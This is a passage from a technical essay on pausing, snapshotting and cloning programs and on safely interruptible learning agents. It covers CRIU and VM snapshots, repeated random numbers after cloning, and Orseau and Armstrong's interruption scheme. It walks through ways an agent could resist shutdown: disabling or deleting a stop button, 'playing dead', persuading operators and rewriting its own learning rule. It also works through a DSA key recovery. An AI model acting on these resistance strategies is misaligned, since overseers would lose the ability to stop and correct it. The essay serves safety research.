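The proof compares a hypervisor with the bare machine it runs on, so it does not rule out an undetectable simulator on a larger computer. A host with 64 gigabytes of memory can simulate a machine with 16, and the guest then runs out of memory exactly where it would on the real one. Guri's definition also counts delay in ticks of the physical machine, which a guest with only a simulated clock cannot read. For a guest without a network, the obstacles are the work of imitating a real machine in every detail and the time the imitation takes to run, both of which Garfinkel and colleagues describe.

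An unnoticed pause is a weaker requirement than transparency. Two runs in the same simulator, one with the pause and one without, must be alike, but neither has to resemble a run on real hardware. A guest that recognises QEMU by an instruction QEMU emulates incorrectly does so in both runs, so this does not reveal the pause. However, a program that detects a debugging tool can expect to be stopped, and many malicious programs change their behaviour for this reason.

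After an hour's pause, the guest's clock is an hour behind, and the next dated message from the network reveals the difference. If the operator sets the clock forward before resuming the guest, the guest can detect the gap by comparing the new time with the last one it read.

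## Saving and restoring a running program

In all the pauses described so far, the program stays in the computer's memory. For a longer pause, an operator can save the program's state to disk as a snapshot, switch the machine off, and resume the program from the snapshot a month later, perhaps on a different computer. The most serious problems arise because an operator can also start the same snapshot twice, which is not possible with a breakpoint.

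### What CRIU saves

CRIU, short for Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace, is a free tool that saves and restores processes on Linux. A process is a running program together with the memory and open files the operating system has assigned to it. According to CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore*, the tool first freezes the process and any others it has started, through the interface that debuggers use. It then uses the operating system to look up the process's open files, the areas of memory it uses and the contents of its registers.

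CRIU can access some of the state only from inside the process. It therefore overwrites a few bytes of code where the process stopped, much as GDB writes INT3, and makes the process reserve extra memory. It copies a longer routine, which its developers call a parasite, into that memory, and the parasite writes out the process's memory. CRIU then removes the parasite and restores the original bytes.

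To restore a process, CRIU turns itself into that process. It creates new processes, reopens their files and fills their memory with the saved contents. Finally, it has to erase its own code to make room for the program's, so a small routine does this from a part of memory that neither CRIU nor the program uses. CRIU also waits until this last stage to restore the program's timers, so that none goes off early.

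### Process numbers

Linux gives every process a number, and programs use these numbers to refer to each other. Suppose a program records that its helper is process 4822 and sends a stop signal to 4822 when the work is done. If the helper is restored as 6010, the signal goes to an unrelated process or to none, so CRIU has to restore the helper with its old number.

*CRIU and the PID dance* (Reber, 2019) explains how CRIU did this. Linux assigns process numbers in order, so CRIU wrote 4821 into the file that records the last number used, created a process, and checked that its number was 4822. If another program had created a process in between, CRIU's process got the wrong number and the restoration failed. A later Linux kernel patch, *fork*, lets CRIU request 4822 directly. The restoration still fails if another process is already using that number, unless the restored processes have their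 own numbering.

CRIU's *What can change after C/R* lists details that may differ after a process is restored, including its start time, its usage statistics and the identifiers of its network sockets. A program that has stored its own start time can detect that it was restored by comparing that time with the current record.

### A clock that must not jump

Linux programs measure intervals with the monotonic clock, which counts seconds from an arbitrary starting point, usually when the machine was switched on. Nobody can set this clock, and it never runs backwards on one machine, but two machines will show different times.

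Suppose CRIU saves a program when the monotonic clock reads 500,000 seconds, and the program is waiting for the clock to reach 500,010. An operator restores the program on a machine that has been on for 2,000 seconds. The program will wait 498,010 seconds, or nearly six days, instead of ten. If it measures how long it has been running, it gets a negative number. Covington (2015), in *clock_gettime(MONOTONIC) changing after restore*, reported large changes in the clock after a restore, and a message on the CRIU mailing list, *The progress of Time namespace*, warned that a program might get stuck or crash.

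Linux has had a remedy since version 5.6, released in 2020. A time namespace is a group of processes for which Linux adds a fixed offset to the monotonic clock. Here the offset is

500,000 − 2,000 = 498,000 seconds.

The restored program first reads 500,000 from the clock, and ten seconds later it reads 500,010, as it should. According to the Linux manual's *time_namespaces(7)*, the offset must be set before the first process enters the namespace, and Linux rejects any later change. The clock therefore cannot jump while the program is running.

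Time namespaces don't change the calendar clock, because adjusting it for each group would have made the kernel more complex and slower. After an hour's pause, the calendar clock has moved on by an hour and the monotonic clock has not. This is weak evidence of a snapshot, since the same thing happens when a laptop sleeps. The original proposal, Safonov and Vagin's *ns* (2018), took a sleeping machine as its ideal.

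Linux also has a boot-time clock, which keeps counting while a computer sleeps, so it would show an hour's sleep on a laptop. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2018) proposed that both clocks continue from where they stopped when a program is restored. The restored program would then have less evidence of its pause than a program on a laptop that had been asleep.

### Programs that use a GPU

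CRIU usually cannot save a program that is using a hardware device. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* explains that the program may have loaded some of its state into the device, and no single method can read that state back from every kind of device. This was a serious limitation for AI, because most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory.

A device's manufacturer knows how to read its state. NVIDIA has added a function to its driver, the software that operates the GPU. The function lets the GPU finish the work it has already received, copies the GPU's memory into the computer's main memory and releases the GPU. CRIU can then save the program in the usual way. CRIUgpu, a system described in 2025, uses such driver functions to save deep-learning programs that run on several GPUs. Many earlier tools had to record a program's requests to the GPU and replay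 them on restoration, which slowed the program even when nobody was saving it. With driver support, an operator can stop a model partway through its training or work and later continue from the same numbers in memory.

### One snapshot, two copies

A new virtual machine takes time to load its software, so cloud companies load it once, take a snapshot, and start many machines from that snapshot. These machines begin with the same memory and even the same registers, which Brooker (2022) calls perhaps the biggest challenge of this method.

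The likeness matters most for random numbers. A program usually gets them from a generator, which keeps a number as its state and calculates the next one from it. Take a toy generator that multiplies its state by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From state 7 it produces

5 × 7 + 3 = 38, remainder 6,

and then 1, 8 and 11. A website uses these numbers as secret login codes. An operator takes a snapshot when the state is 7 and starts two copies. Copy A gives Alice the code 6, and copy B gives Carol the code 6. If the copies share a customer database, Carol can log in as Alice. Real generators have a far larger state, but two copies with the same state and no new input still produce the same numbers.

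Repetition can also expose a secret that the program never sends to anyone. DSA, a method for signing messages, uses a permanent private key x and a new random number k for each signature. Leaving out one detail, a signature s on a message satisfies

k × s = h + x × r,

where h is a number calculated from the message and r is a number calculated from k. Everyone can see s, h and r. One signature gives an attacker one equation with two unknowns, and each further signature normally adds another unknown k. Suppose, however, that two copies sign different messages with the same k. The messages have h = 2 and h = 17, both signatures have r = 4, and the values of s are 6 and 9:

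6k = 2 + 4x
9k = 17 + 4x

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 3k = 15, so k = 5 and x = 7. The attacker has the private key. (The omitted detail is that DSA works with remainders after division by a large number, which does not prevent this calculation.)

### Ristenpart and Yilek's experiments

In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Ristenpart and Yilek tested whether this happened with real software. They began with web browsers, which some people ran in a virtual machine so that they could return to a clean snapshot after visiting a malicious site. To open a secure connection, a browser of the time usually chose a random secret, encrypted it and sent it to the site. Both sides then derived the connection's encryption keys from that secret.

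The researchers loaded a browser, took a snapshot, and reset to it twice, visiting a different server each time. Firefox sent the same secret to both servers in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux, so the owner of one server could have decrypted the browser's traffic with the other. The secrets differed if the user first moved the mouse by about 100 pixels, because Firefox fed mouse movements into its random number generator. Chrome on Linux also repeated its secret if it had visited a secure page before the snapshot. The other browsers tested on Windows never sent the same secret to both servers.

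They then attacked Apache, the most widely used web server for secure connections, set up to sign with DSA. Before each connection, Apache added the time in seconds, its process number and part of its memory to the generator. After a reset, the process number and the memory were the same as before, so only the time could differ. The researchers' script tried to connect every tenth of a second, and the server often began to answer the same number of seconds after each reset.

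The researchers restarted the server five times in each series and compared all ten pairs of runs. In VirtualBox, a common hypervisor, every pair reused a signing number. VirtualBox corrected the guest's clock after each reset, but the server had already started to answer. In VMware, between zero and six pairs reused a number, depending on whether VMware corrected the clock and whether the researchers had just rebooted the host computer. An attacker needs only one such pair to calculate the server's key and impersonate the site.

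Asking the operating system for a new random number just before signing does not reliably help, because a reset also restores the operating system's generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux's generator produced the same bits after every reset.

Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a defence that works even if the program never detects the reset. The program calculates k from both the random number and the message, so different messages get different values of k. Two copies that sign the same message produce the same signature, which gives the attacker no second equation. The method doesn't protect the login codes if the website has nothing else to mix in, in which case the copies need new information.

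### A new identifier for each restored machine

The VM Generation ID lets a guest detect that it has been restored or copied. It is a 128-bit random number that the hypervisor places where the guest can read it, and replaces whenever it restores or copies the guest. Linux has had a driver for it, written by Jason Donenfeld, since version 5.18. When the identifier changes, Linux mixes the new value into its random-number generator.

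In the toy example, suppose copy A receives the identifier 4 and copy B receives 9, and each adds it to the state. Copy A's state becomes 11, so its next code is 10. Copy B's state becomes 16, which leaves remainder 0, so its next code is 3. Linux mixes the values in a more complicated way for the same purpose. The identifier is unique but not secret, so an attacker who knew the old state could still predict the codes.

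Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, the guidance for Amazon's hypervisor for small virtual machines, warns that a program may still draw a repeated random number, because the guest's processors start running before Linux has dealt with the new identifier. Since version 6.8, Linux has notified programs when its random number generator is ready. Operators can also mix new random data into the generator before letting the customer's program resume.

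None of this changes a generator that a program keeps in its own memory. If a website's private generator is in state 7 when the website is copied, both copies will still issue the code 6. Graf (2021) concluded that programs will have to adapt to copying, and that they need notifications to do so. NetBSD, another operating system, has a counter that increases after a copy so that programs can detect the copy and restart their generators. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells customers of Amazon's cloud service to create unique values only after a copy has started. It offers a routine that runs at that moment and a modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library.

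### Whether to hide the pause

The UAPI Group's specification for the identifier, *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, requires it to stay the same when a hypervisor pauses and resumes a guest or moves a running guest to another computer, and to change when a guest returns to an earlier state or becomes one of several copies. This distinction is sensible because another copy may already have used a restored guest's next random number. After an ordinary pause, no other copy has used it, so the guest can safely continue as if nothing had happened.

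Moving a guest can still disrupt its clock. A separate device, VMClock, reports this with a counter that the hypervisor increases after the guest is moved or restored. A change to the Linux kernel added a second counter, which the hypervisor increases only after the guest is restored. A guest that has only been moved can then correct its clock without replacing its identifiers and resetting its network connections.

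By the strict definition, a restoration with a new identifier counts as noticed, because the identifier is an input that would otherwise have been different. Even a program that never reads the identifier receives different random numbers from Linux. But the program cannot tell, since one new random number looks like any other. An operator can therefore inform the operating system of a restoration without giving the program evidence of it.

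Hiding a restoration from a program doesn't work if the program has acted on the outside world since the snapshot was taken. Suppose an AI agent sends a payment, and the operator then restores it from a snapshot taken a minute earlier. The bank has a record of the payment but the agent does not, so the agent may pay again. The operator can tell the agent about the payment, which reveals the restoration, or rely on the bank to reject the duplicate. To hide the restoration safely, the operator needs a snapshot taken after the agent's last outside action.

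## Safely interruptible agents: Orseau and Armstrong's proposal

Orseau and Armstrong introduced their problem in the 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* with the example of a robot that has to be brought in from the rain. A snapshot cannot move the robot, so someone has to stop it and take it indoors. If the robot learns while it works, it may also learn from being interrupted. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

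Their robot can stay in a warehouse and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying is the more important job, so it pays more. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and the robot earns nothing. Ignoring the step it takes to go outside, an outdoor job is worth 1 without these interruptions and

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

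with them, which is less than 0.6. A robot that learns from its rewards will come to stay indoors. The designers chose sensible rewards, and the person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but nothing in the robot's data separates the shutdowns from the job itself. Deleting the interrupted trips from the data doesn't solve the problem, because it biases the robot in a different way.

### Compensating the agent

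Armstrong had worked on a related problem since 2010, under the name utility indifference. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers an AI with an off button. A capable AI would probably work out that the button existed and take control of it before doing anything suspicious. Some people had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong objects that this belief is hard to define, and that false beliefs in a very powerful AI could be dangerous. He proposes changing the AI's values instead.

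In the simplest version, the button's signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. Each outcome in which the signal gets through has the same utility as the otherwise identical outcome in which the device blocks it. The AI therefore gains nothing by protecting itself from the signal, so it behaves as if the device were certain to block it, although it holds no false belief.

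Another version pays the agent for what it loses. In the first section's example, a five-step pause cut the value of an agent's future from 10 to 5.9, which made a detour to disable the stop switch worthwhile. Now suppose the agent receives a compensatory reward of

10 − 5.9 = 4.1

when the pause begins. Its future is worth 10 with or without the pause, so the detour would only cost it reward.

Armstrong was mainly interested in changes of goal, and the same calculation works for them. When an agent switches from utility function u to utility function v, it receives a one-time reward equal to the u it would have expected without the switch minus the v it expects after switching. Armstrong proves that the agent then pursues u until the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch.

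Because of this indifference, the agent would, before the switch, sacrifice any amount of v for a tiny gain in u. It also has no reason to look after the button, and might take it apart if it needed the materials.

The agent may not keep the shutdown mechanism either. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an argument by Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. Suppose an AI expects a utility of 10 from continuing to work and 6 from shutting down properly, so it receives an extra 4 for shutting down. If the AI deletes its shutdown routine, it expects only 1 after someone presses the button, but the extra utility rises to 9. The total is 10 either way, so the AI loses nothing by deleting the routine.

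The size of the compensating reward also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the AI only the reward it would expect to receive once it had reached the button. Such an AI can still get more reward by taking a route that avoids the button.

Armstrong designed these payments to cancel the effect of a single change. With Orseau, he turned to operators who repeatedly interrupt an agent while it learns. According to MIRI, a Berkeley research institute with which Armstrong was also affiliated, utility indifference deals with changes to an agent's goals, while the 2016 paper deals with changes to its policy.

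### Replacing the agent's policy

In Orseau and Armstrong's proposal, an interrupted agent keeps running and receiving observations and rewards, but a different policy, the interruption policy, chooses its actions. The agent's data look as if it had decided to act differently for a while.

In the warehouse, the robot therefore has to drive indoors by itself. If a person carries it, the carrying is an event in its surroundings, which it learns to expect as before. If it drives in under the interruption policy, its surroundings respond to its actions as usual.

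An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, gives a number between 0 and 1 for each possible history of the agent's actions and observations. It might be 1 when the operator has sent a stop signal, or when the robot is about to drive off a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- The number θ (theta), also between 0 and 1, limits how often the interruption takes effect. It can change over time.
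- The interruption policy chooses the agent's actions during an interruption.

At each step, the interruption policy takes over with probability θ × I. The probability that the agent takes a particular action a is therefore

P(a) = θ × I × P_int(a) + (1 − θ × I) × P_own(a),

where P_int(a) is the probability of a under the interruption policy and P_own(a) is its probability under the agent's own policy. Suppose the operator has pressed the button, so I is 1, and θ is 0.8. The interruption policy always heads indoors, while the robot's own policy does so with probability 0.1. The robot then heads indoors with probability

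0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

θ is the chance that the interruption takes effect once somebody has pressed the button, so it is a property of the agent and not of its surroundings. Orseau and Armstrong warn against reading it as the chance that somebody presses the button. With θ at 0.8, pressing the button has no effect at one step in five. This is a strange property for a stop button, and the reason for it is how the agent learns.

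### The definition and the need to explore

An agent cannot learn what its actions do in a situation where they never take effect. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ, the probability that the button interrupts the agent, start low but require it to rise towards 1 over time.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility compares two possible futures for an agent that has run for a long time with interruptions, supposing that no more will come. In one, the agent continues with its own policy. In the other, the best possible policy takes over from the same point. The agent is safely interruptible if the difference in value between these futures shrinks to zero as time passes. This must hold for any initiation function and any interruption policy, given some suitable sequence of values of θ that rises to 1.

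Both futures start from the same history because an interruption may have left the agent somewhere bad, such as in a ditch. The definition requires only that the agent act as well as it can from its current position. In a weaker form, only the average difference over time has to shrink to zero. An agent can meet this weaker condition and still act badly from time to time forever, as long as it does so more and more rarely.

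How slowly θ has to rise depends on how the agent explores. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability, ε, and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. Suppose there are two actions, and on the agent's nth visit to a state both ε and 1 − θ equal 1/√n. The chance that the interruption fails to take effect, the agent explores and it happens to pick the action it rates lower is

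1/√n × 1/√n × 1/2 = 1/(2n).

The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + … grows without limit, so an agent that runs forever tries the action infinitely often. If 1 − θ instead shrinks as fast as 1/n, the terms add up to only about 1.3. The agent can then expect to try the action little more than once, however long it runs, and that may not be enough to learn that the action is good.

With the slower schedule, θ reaches 0.9 at the hundredth visit and 0.99 at the ten-thousandth. An operator who presses the button on the hundredth visit has a one in ten chance that it won't work at that step, which is a serious weakness in an emergency button. The designers could set θ to 1 at the edge of a cliff, but then the agent would never try its own actions there, and the proofs would no longer apply. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

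### An example with two states

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show why maximizing reward given that interruptions happen is the wrong aim for an agent. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent starts in state 1.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | b | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 1 |

Interruptions occur only in state 2, where they force the agent to take b. (Let both actions in state 2 lead back to state 1, as in the table.) Without interruptions, the best policy always chooses a and earns 1 at every step, which is worth

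1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

Now suppose that an interruption takes effect on half of the visits to state 2. An agent that still chooses a earns 1 for the first step and an average of 0.5 for the next. Even if it then earned 1 at every later step, its future would be worth only

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75.

If the agent chooses b in state 1, it stays there, earns 0.9 at every step and is never interrupted. This is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximises its reward with the interruptions included will avoid state 2. If the operator stopped interrupting, this agent would still earn 1.8 when it could earn 2. The difference of 0.2 never shrinks, so the agent is not safely interruptible.

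A safely interruptible agent keeps choosing *a* and accepts a reward of 1.75 or less, which is less than it could collect by avoiding the operator.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

If the agent has finished learning, the designers can simply train it without interruptions and add the interruption scheme to the finished policy. The problem is harder when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it, and whether it is safely interruptible then depends on the learning rule.

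After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, Q-learning and Sarsa revise the Q-value as follows:

Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q-value in s′]

Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, γ is the discount factor, and a′ is the action the agent takes in s′. Sarsa is an on-policy method, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one.

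Suppose the agent in the example has already learned the correct Q-values for a world without interruptions. In state 1, action a has a Q-value of 2 and action b has 1.9. In state 2, a has 2 and b has 1. The learning rate is 0.1. The agent takes a in state 1 and earns 1, and then an interruption forces it to take b in state 2.

| Learning rule | Next action used in the update | New Q-value of a in state 1 |
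|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | a, because it has the highest Q-value | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2 |
| Sarsa | b, because the agent took it | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.95 |
| Safe Sarsa | a, because the agent's own policy chooses it | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2 |

After three interruptions in a row, Sarsa's estimate for a is about 1.86, below the 1.9 for b, so the agent starts to avoid state 2. If interruptions continue to take effect half the time and exploration becomes rare, the estimates settle at 1.7 for a and 1.8 for b. These values correctly account for future interruptions, but a safely interruptible agent should learn to act as if there will be none.

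Q-learning also updates its estimate for the forced action. It records that b in state 2 earned 0 and led back to state 1, which gives b a value of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as before. The agent learns that b is a poor action in state 2 without learning to avoid state 2 itself.

Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, draws a′ from the agent's own policy during an interruption instead of using the action the agent actually takes. In the table, that policy usually chooses a but occasionally explores by choosing b, as ordinary Sarsa would without interruptions.

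Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense, and that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rate has to shrink at a suitable pace, and the interrupted agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. The results therefore apply to an agent that continues to learn after each interruption, not to one that is shut down permanently.

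The repair is closely related to Armstrong's earlier payments. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, observes that the payment needed for a change of policy is the difference between the agent's valuations of its future under the old policy and under the new one. Q-learning's valuation doesn't depend on the policy the agent is following, so the difference is zero. For Sarsa, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculate the correction as α × γ times the difference between the Q-values of the two next actions. Here that is

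0.1 × 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.05,

which is exactly what Sarsa needs to get from 1.95 back to 2.

Yudkowsky summarises the 2016 method as updating the agent, after an interruption, as if it had received exactly the reward it previously expected. That description is closer to the compensatory payments than to what Orseau and Armstrong do. They do not change the rewards, so the agent's data still includes the 0 it earned for the forced action. Q-learning needs no change, and Safe Sarsa changes only the next action used in the update.

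DeepMind's researchers tested this difference in the small world described earlier, where a longer route leads over a button that disables the interruption. They trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, a more elaborate relative of Q-learning, did not. But *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that this result depended on a small change to Rainbow's code. When an interruption replaced the agent's choice of "left" with "up", the change made Rainbow learn from "up".

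### Why the agent has to notice

The change to Rainbow's code shows that this kind of interruption is very different from a breakpoint. A debugger hides its INT3 so that the program behaves as it would have without it, but hiding a forced action from a learning agent changes how the agent behaves.

Suppose an interruption forces b in state 2, but the agent's data lists the action as a, which is what the agent had chosen. Q-learning then blames a for the reward of 0, and its Q-value in state 2 falls from 2 to

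0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.9.

If this happens on half the visits, the estimates in state 1 settle at 1.7 for a and 1.8 for b, as Sarsa's did. The agent learns to avoid the interruption because the record does not show that it happened.

The agent can therefore notice an interruption of this kind. Its memory contains actions that its own policy did not choose, and its later observations follow from those actions. The interruption may also send the agent to places it would not otherwise have visited, so that it learns things in a different order. Safe interruptibility preserves only the policy to which the agent's learning converges, whereas a breakpoint in a simulator preserves every step of the computation.

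Noticing interruptions can be even more important when several agents learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds that the conditions that make agents safely interruptible when they learn from one another's actions are not enough when they learn independently. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

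### An agent for every computable world

Q-learning has to visit every state many times, which is impossible in a world that never repeats itself. Orseau and Armstrong asked whether a much more capable agent could also be safely interruptible. The best-known model of such an agent is AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter. It considers every world a computer program could simulate and plans for the highest expected reward, though no real computer could run it. AIXI also explores too little to be sure of finding the best policy, so Orseau and Armstrong adapted a variant by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that explores at random times.

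This agent has a numbered list of all computable, deterministic worlds, in which the same actions always have the same results. It assumes that it is in the first world on the list that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for that world. If an observation contradicts this assumption, the agent moves on to the next world that fits. From time to time, it acts at random for a while.

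Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often and set θ to 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t. They proved that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every world on the list. If the agent has settled on a wrong world and is following a clearly inferior policy, some sequence of actions, no longer than a fixed length, would produce an observation that rules out that world. Because θ rises slowly, the agent gets infinitely many uninterrupted periods of exploration of that length, so it eventually performs the sequence by chance and drops the wrong world.

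That wait and the wait for a reliable button could both be extremely long. With natural logarithms, θ is about 0.93 after a million steps, so the agent still ignores the button about 7 per cent of the time. θ reaches 0.99 only after about 10⁴³ steps.

### Foresight

The general agent is relevant to Yudkowsky's objection, mentioned in the first section, that safe interruptibility does nothing about an AI that foresees its first shutdown. He thinks the method suits programs that repeat what worked and avoid what did not. An AI that pursues a future outcome has a reason to resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, as soon as it understands that it must keep running to achieve that outcome. A machine built to make paperclips would resist because it expects fewer paperclips if somebody switches it off.

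Orseau and Armstrong offer their theorem as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The agent in the theorem plans ahead and can learn nearly anything about its surroundings, including where the button is and when people press it. Even so, it converges to a policy that ignores interruptions. When it evaluates a plan, it assumes that it will carry out every action in the plan. None of the worlds it considers includes the chance that another policy will take over, because θ and I belong to the agent.

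The theorem therefore refutes the claim that planning ability is enough to make an agent resist, but not Yudkowsky's objection, which concerns an AI that makes correct predictions about itself. Arbital describes the assumption in Q-learning and AIXI as a "kind of blindness" that a general AI would probably not share. An AI that knows it runs on a computer in a particular building can treat the computer as part of the world and predict that a certain signal will make the computer carry out somebody else's actions. For such an AI, the interruption is another event that lowers its reward, as rain was for the warehouse robot. The theorem also describes only the long run, and one successful act of resistance early on could disable the button.

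Even an agent with the required blindness may learn about its shutdown button indirectly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers an agent that plans as if the button did nothing. The agent may still learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap an agent whose button had failed, so it may decide to "play dead" when they press it. Since playing dead reduces its reward, the agent has a reason to persuade its operators not to press the button, or to gain enough power that their reaction no longer matters.

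Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent hands control to a trusted policy, called a mentor, when the reward the agent expects falls too low. They expect this to be more robust because the trigger is inside the agent and does not depend on somebody pressing a button. But they acknowledge that their agent might build a successor without this safeguard, and that the mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

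### Whether an agent would keep the code

Yudkowsky's other objection is that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it. In the two-state example, the safely interruptible agent earns at most 1.75 when it could earn 1.8. If it could rewrite itself and correctly predicted the interruptions, it would earn more by replacing its learning rule with ordinary Sarsa.

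The theorem about the general agent does not cover an agent that changes its own program, because Orseau and Armstrong's framework has no action for doing so. The agent's actions affect the world, and the world affects the agent only through observations and rewards. This describes a program playing a board game reasonably well, but it is less suitable for an AI agent that can access the files containing its own code.

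Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a similar weakness in the compensatory payments. They write that the corrected reward "isn't stable", since an agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose. They suggest making the payment slightly larger than exact indifference requires, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the correction. This might preserve the correction, but the agent would no longer be exactly indifferent to the change.

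### Policy search and scheduled interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether every learning algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible. They single out policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. Such an algorithm may have no separate estimate of the best next action to substitute for the forced one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists plain policy gradient, a widely used policy search method, as not safely interruptible. Later work on changed actions examines more of these algorithms.

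Scheduled interruptions raise a different problem, because operators want the agent to prepare for them without resisting them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is stopped for an hour at two o'clock every night. A warehouse robot should not set out at one minute to two with a box that takes ten minutes to deliver. A safely interruptible robot would set out anyway, because it has learned to act as if no interruption will come. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that getting an agent to prepare in this way may need a completely different solution.

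## Interrupted episodes in the training record

Orseau and Armstrong's agent keeps running during an interruption, so its data have no gap. But many interruptions stop the agent partway through an episode, which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The designers then have to decide how to treat that episode in the agent's training record. They can delete it, mark the stop as its ending, or mark the stop as a cut in an episode that would have continued.

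### Deleting the episode

Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. Action A gives a reward of 0.6. Action B gives 1 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 0.5, so A is better. An operator can tell when B is about to give 0 and stops the agent each time. The designers then delete every interrupted episode. Of 100 episodes with B, about 50 remain, all with a reward of 1. The agent learns to expect 1 from B and always chooses it, so half of its episodes now lead to the situation the operator wants to prevent.

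The operator doesn't have to catch every bad episode for this to happen. If interruptions remove a share p of the episodes in which B would pay 0, the average for B in the remaining record is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p)) = 1 / (2 − p),

which is more than 0.6 as soon as p is more than one third.

In Armstrong's example in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, action b is worth γ/2 in the first state and action a is worth γ/3, where γ is the discount factor. Action a leads by chance to one of two later states, and interruptions occur in only one of them. Once the designers delete the interrupted episodes, a appears always to lead to the other state, and its estimated value doubles to 2γ/3. With γ = 0.9, the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, above the 0.45 for b. The agent therefore switches to a, which makes interruptions more frequent. More exploration does not remove the bias, even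 if a few visits to the interrupted state proceed without interruption so that the agent sees every state infinitely often.

Armstrong warns that trying to fix this by giving more weight to some of the remaining episodes has problems of its own. In the example with A and B, this fix cannot work if the operator catches every bad episode, because no remaining episode contains a 0 for B.

Deleting interrupted episodes is harmless when the interruptions are unrelated to how the episodes would have turned out. If power cuts stop one episode in ten at random, the other nine give the same averages. But operators seldom interrupt at random. If a person brings the warehouse robot in to protect it from rain, the deleted trips are those on which going outside would have done the most damage.

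### Discarding single steps

Designers can sometimes avoid this bias by discarding only the interrupted steps of an episode. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi and colleagues, applies this method to several agents that learn side by side.

In one example, two self-driving cars are on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars and costs them reward, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though this loses it a little reward, and Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road. Bob's car learned this from the interruptions of Adam's car, although it was never interrupted itself.

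An agent that sees only its own actions cannot distinguish another agent's interruption from chance. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. The second agent currently prefers 1 and picks 0 only one time in ten, when it explores. The first agent therefore earns 1 on a tenth of the occasions when it chooses 0. Now let an interruption force the second agent to choose 1 on 80 per cent of steps. The first agent's chance of a match falls to

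0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02,

so its estimate for choosing 0 depends on how often somebody interrupts its partner.

El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that all agents receive a signal after any step in which an interruption affected at least one of them. When agents receive the signal, they discard that step. On the remaining steps, the second agent again chooses 0 one time in ten, and the first agent's estimate no longer depends on the interruptions.

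Their proof requires the decision to interrupt to depend only on the current state and the chosen actions, not on the reward or the next state. The operator in the example with A and B interrupts based on the outcome, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. In Armstrong's example, the method keeps the step that leads into the interrupted state, so the agent still learns how often action a leads there. It learns the state's value from the visits when the interruption fails to take effect. The agents must also explore enough, and their learning rule must not depend on the interruptions, which rules out plain Sarsa but not Q-learning.

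The theorem covers what an agent learns from a single step, given its current estimates. Interruptions can still affect which situations the agents visit most often, and so which of several stable patterns of behaviour they settle into. El Mhamdi and colleagues also expect that agents using neural networks instead of tables of Q-values may overfit to situations that interruptions push them into.

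### An ending or a cut

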